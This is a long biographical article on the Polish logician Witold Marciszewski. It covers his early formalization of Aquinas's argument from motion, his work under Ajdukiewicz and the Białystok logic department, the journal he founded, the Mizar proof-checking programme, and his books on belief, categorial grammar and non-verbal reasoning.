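# Witold Marciszewski: a biography of the Polish logician and philosopher of informatics

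## Who is Witold Marciszewski, and how did he become a logician?

Witold Marciszewski (born 1930) is a Polish logician who founded the logic department at Białystok, in north-eastern Poland, and the journal *Studies in Logic, Grammar and Rhetoric*. According to Kazimierz Trzęsicki's *Witold Marciszewski* (2004), nearly every Polish logic textbook lists Marciszewski's *Small Encyclopedia of Logic* (1970) in its bibliography. In his later work, he examines which parts of human reasoning a machine can carry out. Most of the record of his early career comes from Marciszewski himself or from Trzęsicki, a colleague at Białystok.

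### The argument from motion

Marciszewski was born in Warsaw on 18 November 1930. He finished school there in 1948 and enrolled in the theology faculty of Warsaw University and in the city's seminary. In a 1986 autobiographical note for the quarterly Ruch Filozoficzny, he wrote that he had wanted answers to questions of worldview and had been looking for a force able to resist the irrationalism of public life in what official language later called the period of "errors and distortions". One of his teachers in the theology faculty was the priest Józef Iwanicki (1902–1995), who had spent eleven years abroad studying theology, philosophy and mathematics. According to Pawlak (2000), in *Działalność naukowo-organizacyjna ks. prof. Józefa Iwanickiego*, Iwanicki was interested in using modern logic to make philosophy more exact.

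Marciszewski dates the start of his philosophical career to 7 March 1950, the feast of Thomas Aquinas, when he opened a ceremonial disputation with a logical analysis of Aquinas's argument from motion. He analyzed the version in the thirteenth-century *Summa Theologiae*, where Aquinas argues from the fact that some things move (he counts any change as motion) to a first mover, whom he identifies with God. The Polish logician Salamucha had already formalized the version in another of Aquinas's works, the *Summa contra Gentiles*.

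Formalization means rewriting an argument in symbols so that anyone can check each step against fixed rules. A simplified version of the argument, not Marciszewski's own, runs like this:

1. This thing is moving.
2. For whatever is moving, there is something else that moves it.
3. No chain of movers runs back without end.
4. Therefore something moves other things and is not itself moving.

K*x* stands for "*x* is moving" and M*xy* for "*x* moves *y*". The general premise about movers becomes ∀*y* (K*y* → ∃*x* (*x* ≠ *y* ∧ M*xy*)). One rule of logic permits replacing *y* with the name of a particular thing, *a*. Another permits writing down the part after the arrow once K*a* stands on a line of its own. A person can apply these rules without knowing what motion is, just by comparing the shapes of the formulas with the pattern in the rule. Trzęsicki likewise says that checking whether such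 a proof is correct is an algorithm, a procedure of fixed steps that requires no insight. Finding the proof may still take plenty of insight.

Writing an argument out this way also exposes gaps. According to Trzęsicki, the conclusion Marciszewski wanted was "there exists a being that moves all others", but the three premises above show only that each chain has a first mover, possibly a different one each time. Similarly, every child has a mother, but not all children have the same mother. Proving that there is a single first mover requires adding a premise and defending it.

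### Thomism on an empiricist footing

The plan that grew out of the disputation covered much more than one proof. Logical empiricism, the view linked with the Vienna Circle of the 1920s and 1930s, holds that knowledge rests on observation statements ordered by formal logic. Its adherents accepted only statements that can be checked against observation and analytic statements, which are true solely because of what their words mean. They dismissed metaphysics, including proofs of a first mover, as meaningless.

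Marciszewski wanted to keep the method without the dismissal. In *Philosophical Development & Academic Curriculum*, an account in English, he explains that Thomism, the philosophy built on Aquinas, seemed a suitable partner because Thomists valued Aristotle's empirical attitude and logical rigour. Under his plan, a proof of a first mover would use only observation sentences, such as "this is moving", as premises and only formal rules to reach the conclusion. Trzęsicki calls this programme "empiricist-algorithmic" Thomism and explains that it was attractive because the conclusion would have to be true, since nobody doubts the observation sentences and the rules never lead from truth to falsehood.

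He pursued the plan at the Catholic University of Lublin (KUL), where he began studying philosophy in 1953. KUL had set up a chair of logic in 1946, and Zelić (2012), in *Logika na Katoličkom sveučilištu u Lublinu*, names Iwanicki, Jerzy Kalinowski and Stanisław Kamiński among the logicians who taught there. Marciszewski took his master's degree in 1956 with a thesis on signification in the medieval philosopher Duns Scotus. He received his doctorate on 5 February 1959 for a thesis, supervised by Kamiński, that compared the scholastic theory of necessary propositions with modern theories of analyticity. By then he was teaching logic and the methodology of philosophy at KUL and writing for its journal. BazHum's *Witold Marciszewski*, an index of his articles, includes a short 1958 piece titled "What Is Analytic Philosophy?".

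By the time of the doctorate the plan was in trouble, and Marciszewski later wrote that it "proved hopeless". He indicated why in his comment on a 1959 paper about the logical necessity of metaphysical theses, for which he had formalized several Thomist arguments. Some of the judgements he was dealing with were a priori, meaning that they do not rest on experience, and yet not analytic. One example (not his own) is the premise that everything moving is moved by something else. No collection of observed movements entails this premise, because it covers everything that moves, observed or not. It can also be denied without contradiction, since in Newton's physics a body can travel in a straight line for ever with nothing pushing it. Aquinas's argument needs the premise, but a Thomist who has promised to argue from observation alone is not entitled to use it.

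The empiricist part of the plan failed here, but formalization itself held up well enough. Edward Nieznański, who wrote his doctorate under Iwanicki, kept formalizing Thomist arguments into the 1980s and published a formalized proof of a necessary first being, according to his own entry in the same issue of Ruch Filozoficzny. Anyone can check whether the conclusion of such a proof follows from its axioms, but whether to accept the axioms remains a metaphysical question.

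Marciszewski's first solution was to ask for less certainty. Between 1958 and 1961, while deputy rector of the Warsaw seminary, he wrote a series of essays, many for the Catholic monthly *Znak*, and came to treat claims in philosophy and in the foundations of theology as hypotheses. He names as influences Karl Popper, the philosopher of science who held that a theory stands only until a test refutes it, and Pascal, from whom he took the idea of faith as a decision under risk. The logician Innocenty Bocheński sent *Znak* a postcard from Fribourg praising the editors for publishing this line of thought.

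By Marciszewski's account, both his critics and the diocesan authorities found his position contrary to Catholic doctrine, particularly his denial that a believer who lacks certainty is morally at fault. The authorities withdrew his permission to publish. He asked to be released from his clerical duties, and Cardinal Stefan Wyszyński granted the request in 1961.

### Ajdukiewicz and the Lwów–Warsaw School

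That year he joined a research project on the methodology of the empirical sciences at the Polish Academy of Sciences, under Kazimierz Ajdukiewicz (1890–1963). Ajdukiewicz belonged to the Lwów–Warsaw School, the Polish movement in logic and analytic philosophy that Kazimierz Twardowski began in Lwów (now Lviv, in Ukraine) in 1895. Thirty of Twardowski's pupils came to hold university chairs. The school included the logicians Jan Łukasiewicz, Stanisław Leśniewski and Alfred Tarski. Its members shared mainly a way of working. Writing in Ruch Filozoficzny, Jan Woleński quotes one member's remark that the school could produce both spiritualists and materialists. He also quotes Tadeusz Kotarbiński's description of it as a school of correctness in reasoning and in speech. Woleński adds that most members shared some general views, including that truth is absolute and does not depend on who is judging.

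For Marciszewski the project was a chance to settle accounts with empiricism in discussion with Ajdukiewicz himself. The result was a paper of 1963, "Reductionism in the Light of an Analysis of Observation Statements". Reductionism here is the demand that every theory in empirical science reduce to observation sentences. In the 1950s Marciszewski had found that such sentences are too few to support Thomist metaphysics. Now he argued that even they depend on something that nobody observes. The argument has four steps:

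1. Observation issues in sentences such as "this is red", and these need predicates, in this case "red".
2. A language gets its observational predicates by pointing. A teacher points at a tomato and says "red"; philosophers call this ostensive definition.
3. Pointing works only if the learner takes the tomato as a sample of a class, namely everything that matches it in colour.
4. Nobody can introduce the idea of a class by pointing in its turn without arguing in a circle or starting an infinite regress.

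So the empirical sciences presuppose at least one concept that does not come from experience, and the postulates that define it are not empirical either.

The class in the third step is an equivalence class. Everything has the same colour as itself; if *a* has the same colour as *b*, then *b* has the same colour as *a*; and if *a* has the same colour as *b* and *b* has the same colour as *c*, then *a* has the same colour as *c*. A relation with these three properties sorts things into classes that do not overlap, and the tomato *t* belongs to the class {*x* : *x* has the same colour as *t*}. Matching by eye meets the third condition only roughly, since a row of shades, each indistinguishable from the next, can lead from red to orange. The argument still holds, because the learner still has to take the tomato as representing other things.

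Suppose the teacher shows a heap of red things and then a heap of round things, and says "class" each time. The learner has to take the two heaps as samples of classes in general, which is circular because it already requires the idea of a class that the lesson was supposed to provide. If the teacher answers that the learner relies on a higher idea, a class of classes, then that idea needs its own lesson, and so does the next higher one.

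Marciszewski calls the conclusion "fairly trivial". He also recalls that most Warsaw philosophers of the time thought it unscientific, though his account is the only source for this.

An empiricist could reply that a pigeon can learn to peck at red discs and leave green ones alone, yet nobody credits it with a concept of class. Perhaps a child learns "red" in much the same way, with repetition and correction building up a habit of sorting, and pointing needs nothing more. Then the learner doesn't need the idea of a class, and the regress never starts.

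This is a plausible account of how people learn words, and it defeats the third step if that step is about what goes on in a learner's head. It does much less for reductionism, which was a thesis about the language of science. Scientists generalize over red things, count them and compare them with other things. To say exactly what "red" applies to, they have to talk about classes or use equivalent logical devices. A person with a well-trained habit can pick out the red things in a room without knowing what a class is, and further sorting will not define the word.

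Logical empiricists generally regarded logic as analytic and did not claim that it comes from observation, and they could still treat postulates about classes as rules that scientists adopt for their language. Marciszewski would then be right that the postulates are not empirical, but it would not follow that pure reason is a source of knowledge. His argument works against the strict claim that every concept in science goes back to pointing, though it leaves open where the remaining concepts come from. He later described it as his first step toward a theory of innate ideas like that of Leibniz, the seventeenth-century philosopher he began to study closely in the 1980s, but the paper's argument is not enough by itself to establish such a theory.

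### Warsaw University and the habilitation

The paper helped him get a post in the chair of logic at Warsaw University, which Janina Kotarbińska held, as Tadeusz Kotarbiński had before her. Sources disagree on whether he left KUL in 1961 or 1962, and on whether he joined Warsaw University in 1962, 1963 or 1964. A permanent job at the Academy's Institute of Philosophy, then under Adam Schaff, required ideological declarations, and Trzęsicki reports that Marciszewski would not make them.

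Trzęsicki also repeats a story Marciszewski told about looking for work. Marciszewski offered to teach at the university for free. The dean, the logician Roman Suszko, asked him whether someone who works receives pay, and Marciszewski said yes. Suszko replied that, as a logician, he then had to accept that someone who receives no pay does not work. The inference is valid, because "if A, then B" implies "if not B, then not A", but the premise is false, because Marciszewski's own offer was a counterexample.

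In the second half of the 1960s, Marciszewski mainly studied belief. He had already looked at reported speech, sentences in which one person states what another thinks, in Ajdukiewicz's project. In 1967 he published a paper on four roles of the word "believe" and another on the notion of accepting a statement, which he analysed with the propositional calculus, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". He traces this work to the public dispute over certainty in faith.

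During the same years he translated *The Concept of Mind* by the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who argued that the mind is not a thing in its own right. The translation came out in 1970 as *Czym jest umysł?* (What Is the Mind?), a title that, as Trzęsicki remarks, goes against Ryle's purpose by suggesting that there is such a thing. Marciszewski had hoped that philosophy could make progress by analysing language, but while working on this translation he saw how much a language depends on its culture, and he gave up the idea. When he said in a discussion that Ryle's arguments lost their force in Polish, a colleague named Hiż replied that the originals were in a particular kind of English, one with an "Oxford accent".

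On 26 October 1971 Marciszewski passed the examination for his habilitation at Warsaw University. This Polish degree ranks above the doctorate and qualifies a scholar for independent research and teaching. His thesis, on the logic of belief, became a book in 1972. On 1 October of that year he became a docent, the first independent academic post, at Warsaw University's branch in Białystok. The habilitation also allowed him to receive the titles of extraordinary professor in 1979 and ordinary professor in 1987.

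## What did he build at Białystok?

Białystok had no logic department when Marciszewski arrived as a docent in 1972. He first headed a department of philosophy and sociology at Warsaw University's branch in the city, then set up a separate logic department in 1975. He ran the department, which went by several names, for about thirty years and stayed on when the branch became the independent University of Białystok in 1997. Trzęsicki lists Marciszewski as head until 2004, but the list may stop there because Trzęsicki was writing that year. *Editors*, a biographical page on Marciszewski's blog, gives 2005.

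### The department and the vice-rectorship

The department was small, with nine members around 2000, according to the University of Białystok's *The Department of Logic, Informatics and Philosophy of Science*. Marciszewski supervised eight doctorates in all. One was Trzęsicki's, on the coherence of texts, so Trzęsicki's account of the department was written by a former student of Marciszewski.

Its first large subject was text processing. Between 1975 and 1980 the Polish Academy of Sciences' Documentation Centre paid for research on how to summarize, index and search scientific writing by fixed rules. Trzęsicki remembers the perforated cards and the shakers that sorted them, and he regards the work as a forerunner of text mining. But Marciszewski later judged that his attempts to describe a whole text formally, as linguists describe a sentence, had little success, and he concluded that no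 algorithm could capture such complicated structures of thought.

He also taught abroad. In 1973 and 1974 he lectured on logic at a teacher-training college in Halle, East Germany, and in 1985 he gave a series of lectures in Groningen, Utrecht and Amsterdam at the invitation of the Beth Foundation. He spent a semester of 1987 at the University of Salzburg, where his seminar formalized Leibniz's proof of God's existence from motion, which closely resembles the argument he had analysed as a student in 1950. He returned to Salzburg in 1988 to teach the history of logic. From 2000 he also lectured at Collegium Civitas in Warsaw, and headed a department of social-science methodology at a college of public administration in Białystok.

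In 1981, with the Solidarity movement raising hopes of political change, Marciszewski became vice-rector of Warsaw University in charge of the Białystok branch. It was his only spell in university government, and it was short. In his election programme he argued that a college without centuries of tradition or famous names could belong to the academic vanguard if it relied on its youth and was stubborn about its intellectual ambitions.

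Trzęsicki writes that Marciszewski held the office from September 1981 until the martial-law authorities removed him in January 1982. Marciszewski gives the dates as September 1980 to February 1981 on his own English page, although he too writes that the military authorities dismissed him. Trzęsicki's dates are almost certainly right, because the government declared martial law only on 13 December 1981 and the election programme was for the 1981–1984 term.

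### A journal for the trivium

In 1980 Marciszewski founded an English-language yearbook, *Studies in Logic, Grammar and Rhetoric*. The title refers to the trivium, the three arts of language that medieval students learned first. Grammar deals with whether a string of words is a sentence, logic with what follows from that sentence, and rhetoric with how a speaker persuades an audience to accept it.

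The editors also had a modern reason for keeping grammar, logic and rhetoric together. The American philosopher Charles S. Peirce wrote in 1868 of a trivium of formal sciences, and the journal's statement *On This Journal's New Editorial Policy*, from about 2006, takes up the idea that grammar and rhetoric can be treated formally, as logic is. Early issues carried Guido Küng's study of Abelard's views on universals, Lynne Broughton's paper on the philosophy behind Noam Chomsky's grammars, and a paper by Vesco Marinov of Stanford on how a computer might check mathematical proofs.

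The statement's example of formal rhetoric is a paper by Kuno Lorenz on dialogic logic, which treats an argument as a game in which one player defends a claim and the other attacks it. A player who defends "if A, then B" has to defend B once the opponent has granted A. The defender may assert an elementary statement only if the opponent has already asserted it. The defender of "if A, then A" always wins, because the opponent must grant A and the defender then repeats it. The logically valid statements are those a defender can hold against every attack. Marciszewski used Paul Lorenzen's version of this approach in his own logic course.

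Marciszewski edited the first issues with Jerzy Kopania. Halina Święczkowska, another of his former doctoral students, later joined Kopania and then ran the journal alone for many years. Marciszewski became chair of the advisory board in 2001.

By then the contents had moved a long way from medieval universals. A 1998 volume marked the centenary of Emil Post, a pioneer of the theory of computation who was born in Augustów, not far from Białystok, and a 2002 volume dealt with Friedrich Hayek and the free market. The policy statement concedes that economics may seem out of place in a logic journal and gives two reasons for including it. The first is that whether an algorithm can solve a problem is a question for mathematical logic, even when the problem is how to set prices. The second is that people in the Renaissance identified rhetoric with politics. The first reason is stronger, since the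 second would justify publishing almost any political essay.

According to the same statement, refereeing at foreign journals was slow and some authors with good papers needed help with their English. *Studies* could offer quicker decisions, referees in Poland and language editing. This was a reply to the possible objection that strong research teams do not need promotion and weak ones do not deserve it. The statement also proposes special volumes on particular Polish departments, to revive a foreign interest in Polish logic that had begun to fade.

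The journal did attract authors from abroad. The University of Białystok's *Studies in Logic. Grammar and Rhetoric* lists Jeremy Avigad and Thomas Hales, both prominent in computer-checked mathematics, among the journal's contributors. It also describes a series on argumentation, begun in 2009, whose first two issues brought together 34 researchers from ten countries. The journal was then a quarterly with a print run of 150.

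*Studies in Logic, Grammar and Rhetoric* is now an open-access journal of the university, edited by Beata Piecychna. It now publishes less often. Its list of issues (2025) shows four in 2021, one a year from 2022 to 2024, and one in June 2025.

For the journal's fortieth anniversary, Marciszewski (2020), then about ninety, contributed a nine-page essay, *What Logic and Grammar Bring to the Issue of Solvability?* It uses two arts of the trivium to approach a question about computing. *The progress of science from a computational point of view* (2019) also discusses solvability, contrasting problems that an algorithm can settle with problems that call for mathematical intuition.

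### Mizar and the state programme

The department's best-known connection is with Mizar, a system in which mathematicians write proofs in a formal language and a computer checks them. Its author was Andrzej Trybulec (died 2013), a topologist. He first presented it on 14 November 1973 at Warsaw University's Institute of Library Science and Scientific Information, according to Naumowicz (2025) in *Mizar*. The venue suited his aims, because he wanted an information system for mathematics as well as a proof checker. The computer would store papers, find errors and repeated theorems, and partly translate the text into natural languages. These interests overlapped with Marciszewski's work on indexing and summaries. Trybulec's project moved to Białystok in 1976, a year after the logic department opened.

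A short proof shows what Mizar does. Read P[x,y] as "x moves y", and "st" as "such that". The theorem is that if one thing moves everything, then everything has a mover. In current Mizar notation, leaving out the declarations of x, y and P, it looks like this:

```
(ex x st for y holds P[x,y]) implies (for y holds ex x st P[x,y])
proof
  given x such that A: for y holds P[x,y];
  let y;
  take x;
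  thus P[x,y] by A;
end;
```

The "given" line assumes the first half of the theorem, names the universal mover x and labels the assumption A. "Let y" introduces an arbitrary thing. "Take x" specifies x as the mover of y, and the last line states what remains to be shown and cites A as the reason. One part of the program compares the outline of the proof with the form of the theorem, and another checks that each step follows from the lines it cites.

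The converse is the mistake that threatened Marciszewski's early argument from motion. Suppose A is only the assumption that everything has some mover. To prove that a single thing moves everything, an author must now write "take" before "let", choosing x before y is given. But A provides a mover only for a given y, so the checker rejects the last line.

The style goes back to the Lwów–Warsaw School. In 1934 Stanisław Jaśkowski published a system in which a proof may begin with a supposition and draw consequences from it, as in ordinary mathematical writing. Marciszewski described Mizar as a "Jaśkowski-style" system in a 1994 paper. The checker fills in only the small steps it classifies as obvious. Paulson (2026), in *Mizar*, explains that this limit guarantees that the program finishes. It also means that Mizar may reject a correct step because it is too big, and the user then has to break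 it up.

Marciszewski contributed mainly organisation and money. He designed and directed a state research programme, "Logical Systems and Algorithms for Computerized Checking of Proof Correctness". Most accounts say it began in 1986 or 1987 and ended in 1990. Trzęsicki says it involved twelve institutions, while the University of Białystok says ten. The programme paid for three computer laboratories at Białystok and led to two logic textbooks that used Mizar. It also supported the historical research behind *Mechanization of Reasoning in a Historical Perspective*, which Marciszewski wrote with Roman Murawski. He has never claimed to have created Mizar, which he describes on his English page as the programme's main success and credits to Trybulec.

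The Mizar team's own history indicates that the programme played a large role. *The Role of the Mizar Mathematical Library for Interactive Proof Development in Mizar* (Bancerek, Byliński and colleagues, 2017) reports that about a hundred researchers and students took part and wrote almost 250 Mizar articles, which are files of checked mathematics. Roman Matuszewski, who co-wrote the history, worked in Marciszewski's department, so the account is not independent, but the number of articles is solid evidence.

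Those articles also exposed a weakness in the program, which accepted without proof the statements each author listed at the start of a file. An author who listed both "every set has a member" and "there is an empty set" could then prove anything, and the checker would not report an error. In an experimental topology course, students were at first supposed to rely only on facts that others had already proved. But proving simple facts about sets was so tedious that the teachers let students assume those too.

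The remedy was a common library, the Mizar Mathematical Library, which the team symbolically dates from 1 January 1989. Its articles all use the axioms of standard set theory, plus an axiom of Alfred Tarski's which implies that very large sets exist. A new article can import theorems proved in earlier ones, so authors no longer have to assume them.

Western researchers paid little attention to this work until the 1990s. Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, attributes that largely to the Cold War. In 1993 a group of researchers issued the QED Manifesto, a proposal to formalize all known mathematics by computer, and its organisers then discovered how far Mizar had got. The Białystok department organised the second QED workshop in 1995, and John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, attended. Paulson sees Mizar's influence in Isabelle's readable proof language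 and in the libraries since built for other systems.

The library is still growing. Bancerek and colleagues counted 59,076 theorems in 2017, and Naumowicz reported more than 73,000 in June 2025, in 1,498 articles by over 270 authors. *Growing Mathlib* (2025) calls it the oldest and perhaps the largest library of formalized mathematics, at 3.7 million lines. Mathlib, the main library for the newer system Lean, had 1.9 million lines in 2025, according to *FormaTheoria* (2026). Line counts are a rough measure, because the same proof may take more lines in one language than in another.

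Lean now attracts work on a larger scale than Mizar does. *FormaTheoria* alone describes more than 994,000 lines of Lean on the theory of finite groups. Mizar's theorems are now also used as data. *AIProver* (2026), which presents an AI system for formalizing research mathematics, translates thousands of them into ordinary mathematical prose for its collection of problems. New Mizar articles still appear in the journal *Formalized Mathematics*, which began in 1990 and reached its 34th volume in 2026.

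### The foundation, the conferences and calculemus.org

In 1991, as the state programme was ending, Marciszewski and his wife set up the Foundation for Informatics, Logic and Mathematics, which supported research and published books. He headed it until 2009. One of its first projects was a 1995 Polish edition of Tarski's classic introduction to logic, with an afterword by Marciszewski.

He had been organising conferences since the 1970s, when he ran the logic section of the Polish philosophical congress in Lublin. In 1990 he arranged a symposium in Kraków for the centenary of his mentor Ajdukiewicz, and the next year he was the Polish organiser of a British–Polish meeting on logic and philosophy in Oxford. After a conference on Post in Białystok in 1997, he held a series in the mountain resort of Zakopane. These covered Turing machines (1998), Hilbert's question whether an algorithm can decide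 every logical formula (1999), the difference between what follows from axioms and what can be formally derived from them (2000), and the free market as an information-processing system (2002).

The website calculemus.org grew out of another state project, an electronic information system for philosophy in Poland that Marciszewski directed from 1992 to 1994. Trzęsicki dates the site to 1995 in one place and to 1998 in another. *Calculemus* is Latin for "let us calculate", which Leibniz imagined two philosophers saying to settle a dispute. The site hosted the online periodical *Mathesis Universalis*, which Marciszewski had started in 1996, a database on logic in Poland, and a forum on the information society. From 1999 he also posted his lectures and exercises there. Trzęsicki calls him the first philosopher in Poland to use computers and networks for scholarly work, though this would be hard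 to check.

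## What are his main books about?

In 2004 Trzęsicki published a list of works that Marciszewski had chosen and annotated. It contains five monographs, and Marciszewski said he had written about 200 scholarly articles.

### Rational belief

The first monograph, *Foundations of the Logical Theory of Belief* (1972), was his habilitation thesis. Marciszewski wanted to state more exactly what makes a belief rational. His tools were meaning postulates, formulas that lay down part of what a word means. Let C(*a*, *p*) stand for "*a* is certain that *p*" and B(*a*, *p*) for "*a* believes that *p*". Two simple postulates of this kind, though not ones from the book, are:

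- C(*a*, *p*) → B(*a*, *p*): whoever is certain of something believes it.
- C(*a*, *p*) → ¬B(*a*, ¬*p*): whoever is certain of something does not also believe the opposite.

These formulas contain only the constants of classical logic and the words for believing and being certain. They do not describe how people behave. Someone who breaks the second postulate is either irrational or uses "certain" in another sense.

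Marciszewski examined two classical accounts of rational belief: Descartes's, based on deductive proof, and that of Hume and other empiricists, based on probability. The accounts give different results when someone combines beliefs. If two statements are certain, the statement that joins them with "and" is also certain. If two independent statements each have a probability of 0.9, the joint statement has a probability of only 0.81, and with seven such statements the probability falls below one half. According to Trzęsicki, Marciszewski classified beliefs by how a person comes to accept them and gave each class its own criteria of rationality. In this classification, certainty has degrees, and Descartes's kind is the highest.

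Marciszewski later criticized the book for assuming, as Descartes and Hume did, that people form rational beliefs entirely in consciousness. Studying Pascal and Leibniz, whom he had left out of the thesis, and working with computers changed his mind. He came to think that unconscious mechanisms process much of the information behind human beliefs, and that some of this information is inborn. In a 1997 paper he compared these mechanisms to the "demons" of the Unix operating system, programs that run without the user's knowledge. The nervous system might contain similar programs for moving about in space, and their contents would become a belief only when the person became aware of them.

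This criticism mostly narrows the book's scope rather than refuting it. The 1972 postulates can still describe beliefs that people consciously hold, but they leave out much of the processing that produces those beliefs. For example, a walker who steps over a kerb uses information about its height without having accepted any statement about it.

### Reference works and categorial grammar

Marciszewski initiated and edited three encyclopedias of logic, which explain methods rather than defend a thesis. He wrote about 30 per cent of the *Small Encyclopedia of Logic* (1970, expanded in 1988) and close to half each of the *Dictionary of Logic as Applied in the Study of Language* (1981) and its Polish adaptation, *Formal Logic* (1987). He assembled an international team for the *Dictionary* in 1978. It was for readers who study language, and his chapters cover predicate logic, natural deduction,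 formal grammars and the theory of definition. *Formal Logic* also deals with applications to computer science, and it includes his work on decision procedures, which are algorithms for determining whether a formula is valid.

One of the methods in both volumes is categorial grammar, which his mentor Ajdukiewicz helped to create. It gives each expression a logical type and computes whether a string of expressions forms a sentence. There are two basic types, *n* for names and *s* for sentences. An expression of type *s*/*n* needs a name to make a sentence, so "sleeps" has this type. An adverb such as "soundly" turns one expression of type *s*/*n* into another, so its type is (*s*/*n*)/(*s*/*n*). "Mary sleeps soundly" then works out in two steps:

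1. "Soundly" combines with "sleeps": (*s*/*n*)/(*s*/*n*) and *s*/*n* give *s*/*n*.
2. "Sleeps soundly" combines with "Mary": *s*/*n* and *n* give *s*.

The types cancel much as fractions do, and since the result is *s*, the string is a sentence. With "Mary soundly" nothing cancels. (This simple version ignores word order.)

The types are harder to choose in reported speech, which Marciszewski had studied since the 1960s. "Mary believes that snow is white" can be analyzed in two ways, and both give it the type *s*, for sentence. In the first, "that" turns the sentence "snow is white" into a name, and belief is a relation between Mary and whatever "that snow is white" names. In the second, "that" attaches to the verb, so "believes that" takes a name on one side and a sentence on the other, without introducing an extra object.

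Logicians care about the choice because reported speech seems to break ordinary rules. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, yet Mary can believe that the morning star is a planet without believing that the evening star is one. Trzęsicki writes that Marciszewski used his analysis of "that" to explain such apparent paradoxes.

In 1988 he edited the anthology *Categorial Grammar* with Wojciech Buszkowski and Johan van Benthem, whom Trzęsicki counts among the world's foremost specialists. Marciszewski contributed a history of the subject and a case study, "How Freely Can Categories Be Assigned to Expressions of Natural Language?" There he combined the possible types to obtain 120 syntactic analyses of reported speech, then rejected all but eleven because they failed intuitive criteria of correctness that other scholars had proposed.

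So the types are far more constrained than the number of combinations suggests, but they are not fixed. The count of eleven analyses depends on the criteria, and a linguist with stricter intuitions would keep fewer. An algorithm can list the candidates and check that each one yields a sentence, but choosing among them takes judgement about what the sentence means. Marciszewski presented reported speech as a test of how far grammar can be reduced to algorithms.

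### Reasoning without words

His second monograph, *Methods of Analysing Scientific Texts* (1977), developed his work on summaries and indexes. In *Logic from a Rhetorical Point of View* (1994), he turned to the reasoning people use to convince one another. His 1991 Polish book has nearly the same title but different contents. In the English book, he asks how symbolic logic can help explain the intuitive reasoning people do with an object in mind and no formulas.

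The opening chapter, *On the Rhetorical Point of View*, begins with the decline of rhetoric. In the seventeenth century, Jesuit missionaries had to persuade audiences in China and Paraguay, where Cicero's rules were of little use. Meanwhile, Bacon and Descartes attacked Aristotle's logic, on which rhetoric depended, as useless for making discoveries. Descartes proposed rules to guide an intelligent mind, while Leibniz wanted a calculus that a machine could carry out.

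Marciszewski draws most on Pascal, who described a kind of intelligence he called *esprit de finesse* without trying to give it rules. Pascal contrasted it with the mathematician's reasoning from premises laid out in order. A person with *finesse* judges practical matters from premises so fine and numerous that they are "felt rather than seen". Marciszewski translates the term as "acumen" and suggests how a brain could produce it. Nerve cells have an astronomical number of connections, so the brain can combine countless partial data into a conclusion even though no single cell records a whole premise. The person perceives the result but cannot say how it came about.

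To show that reasoning can do without words, Marciszewski (1994), in *Reasoning, Logic and Intelligence*, the book's seventh chapter, uses the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler's chimpanzee Sultan. After many attempts to get at fruit beyond its reach, Sultan fitted one bamboo stick into another. Marciszewski reconstructs the inference in an elementary version of Mizar, starting from this general assumption:

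D(*n*, *t*, *z*) ∧ S(*z*, *x*, *y*) ∧ L(*z*, *s*) → R(*n*, *t*, *s*)

If the agent *n* is at distance *z* from the object *t*, *z* is the sum of the lengths *x* and *y*, and the stick *s* has length *z*, then *n* reaches *t* using *s*.

He wrote three versions of the proof. In the first, one step applies the general assumption to this ape, this fruit and this stick, and another draws the conclusion. The second does both in a single step. The third starts from an assumption only about this particular stick. Mizar's checker accepted all three, so a reasoner can validly reach the same conclusion in different ways, and a brain need not use the textbook one.

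Marciszewski calls the medium of such reasoning the internal code. He defines a code as a system with rules for forming and transforming expressions, which also structures the signals that pass between the parts of a society, a computer or a nervous system. Polish and English are external codes. He models the internal code on machine code. A user types a proof in Mizar's language, but the computer processes patterns of electric pulses. The philosopher Jerry Fodor had already proposed a "language of thought". Marciszewski agrees with Fodor that words and sentences have counterparts in the brain, but follows the mathematician John von Neumann, who conjectured that the nervous system's logic differs in structure from any language people speak.

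He also uses the internal code to explain an old puzzle about proof. A geometer draws one triangle, proves that its angles add up to two right angles and concludes that this holds for all triangles, although generalizing from one case is normally a mistake. Kant answered that the geometer attends only to how one constructs a triangle and ignores this triangle's size and shape. Marciszewski adds that the brain can process the particular triangle and the general concept at the same time, whereas on paper one line has to follow another.

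The evidence for these claims is uneven. Sultan's success is good evidence that an animal can solve a problem without words, but it doesn't show that the animal used a code with rules. His many failed attempts mean he could also have succeeded by trial and error. The Mizar proofs establish that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, which would be true whatever Sultan was thinking. Marciszewski calls the comparison of the three versions a thought experiment and leaves readers to decide which is closest to their own thinking. This is a weak test because, by his own account, people cannot observe most of this processing.

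The comparison with computers proves that inference can run in a code that nobody speaks. But engineers wrote the rules of machine code, and the dispute is about whether the brain works by rules of that sort. Marciszewski also tells of a chimpanzee that knew signs for "hard" and "plum" but none for "nut", and asked for a "hard plum" when it wanted a nut. He admits that he found the story in a newspaper that gave no references and that some psychologists he consulted were sceptical.

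Jan Woleński reviewed the book in 1994. *A Dialogue on the Role of Logic*, which he wrote with Marciszewski, sets his comments beside Marciszewski's replies. Woleński praised the historical material but had doubts about "mind-philosophical logic", Marciszewski's name for a logic of intelligence. Marciszewski had likened it to deontic logic, the logic of obligation. Woleński pointed out that deontic logic has an explicit calculus and the new field did not, and Marciszewski gave up the comparison.

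Woleński's main objection concerned the rhetorical correctness of arguments. If this is only logical validity, it is too weak for a theory of persuasion. If it is something more, logic cannot define it. Under one of the book's rules, for example, speakers should show the thing itself and give it the most illuminating name in their audience's language. A speaker who picks a dull name breaks this rule without making a logical mistake. Marciszewski replied that he meant the rule as advice for the mind, like Descartes's rules, and had not tried to widen the concept of validity.

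They also discussed how the brain stores concepts. Marciszewski had accepted the connectionist view that a concept is spread over many places in a network. He compared it to a set of axioms. No single postulate of geometry defines a line, but together the postulates fix how the word is used. The comparison is helpful but hard to reconcile with the internal code, because axioms are sentences with a grammar, and a network of impulses may have nothing that corresponds to a grammar.

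Finally, Woleński objected that the case studies show only that arguments contain some logic and that logic helps to evaluate them. Marciszewski answered that this was what he had wanted to show. He said that a logic for everything people do in reasoning would have to suit the "hardware" it runs on, and that current symbolic logic does not. The book thus argues for seeking the logic of the internal code but does not supply one.

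### Popular books and the study of argument

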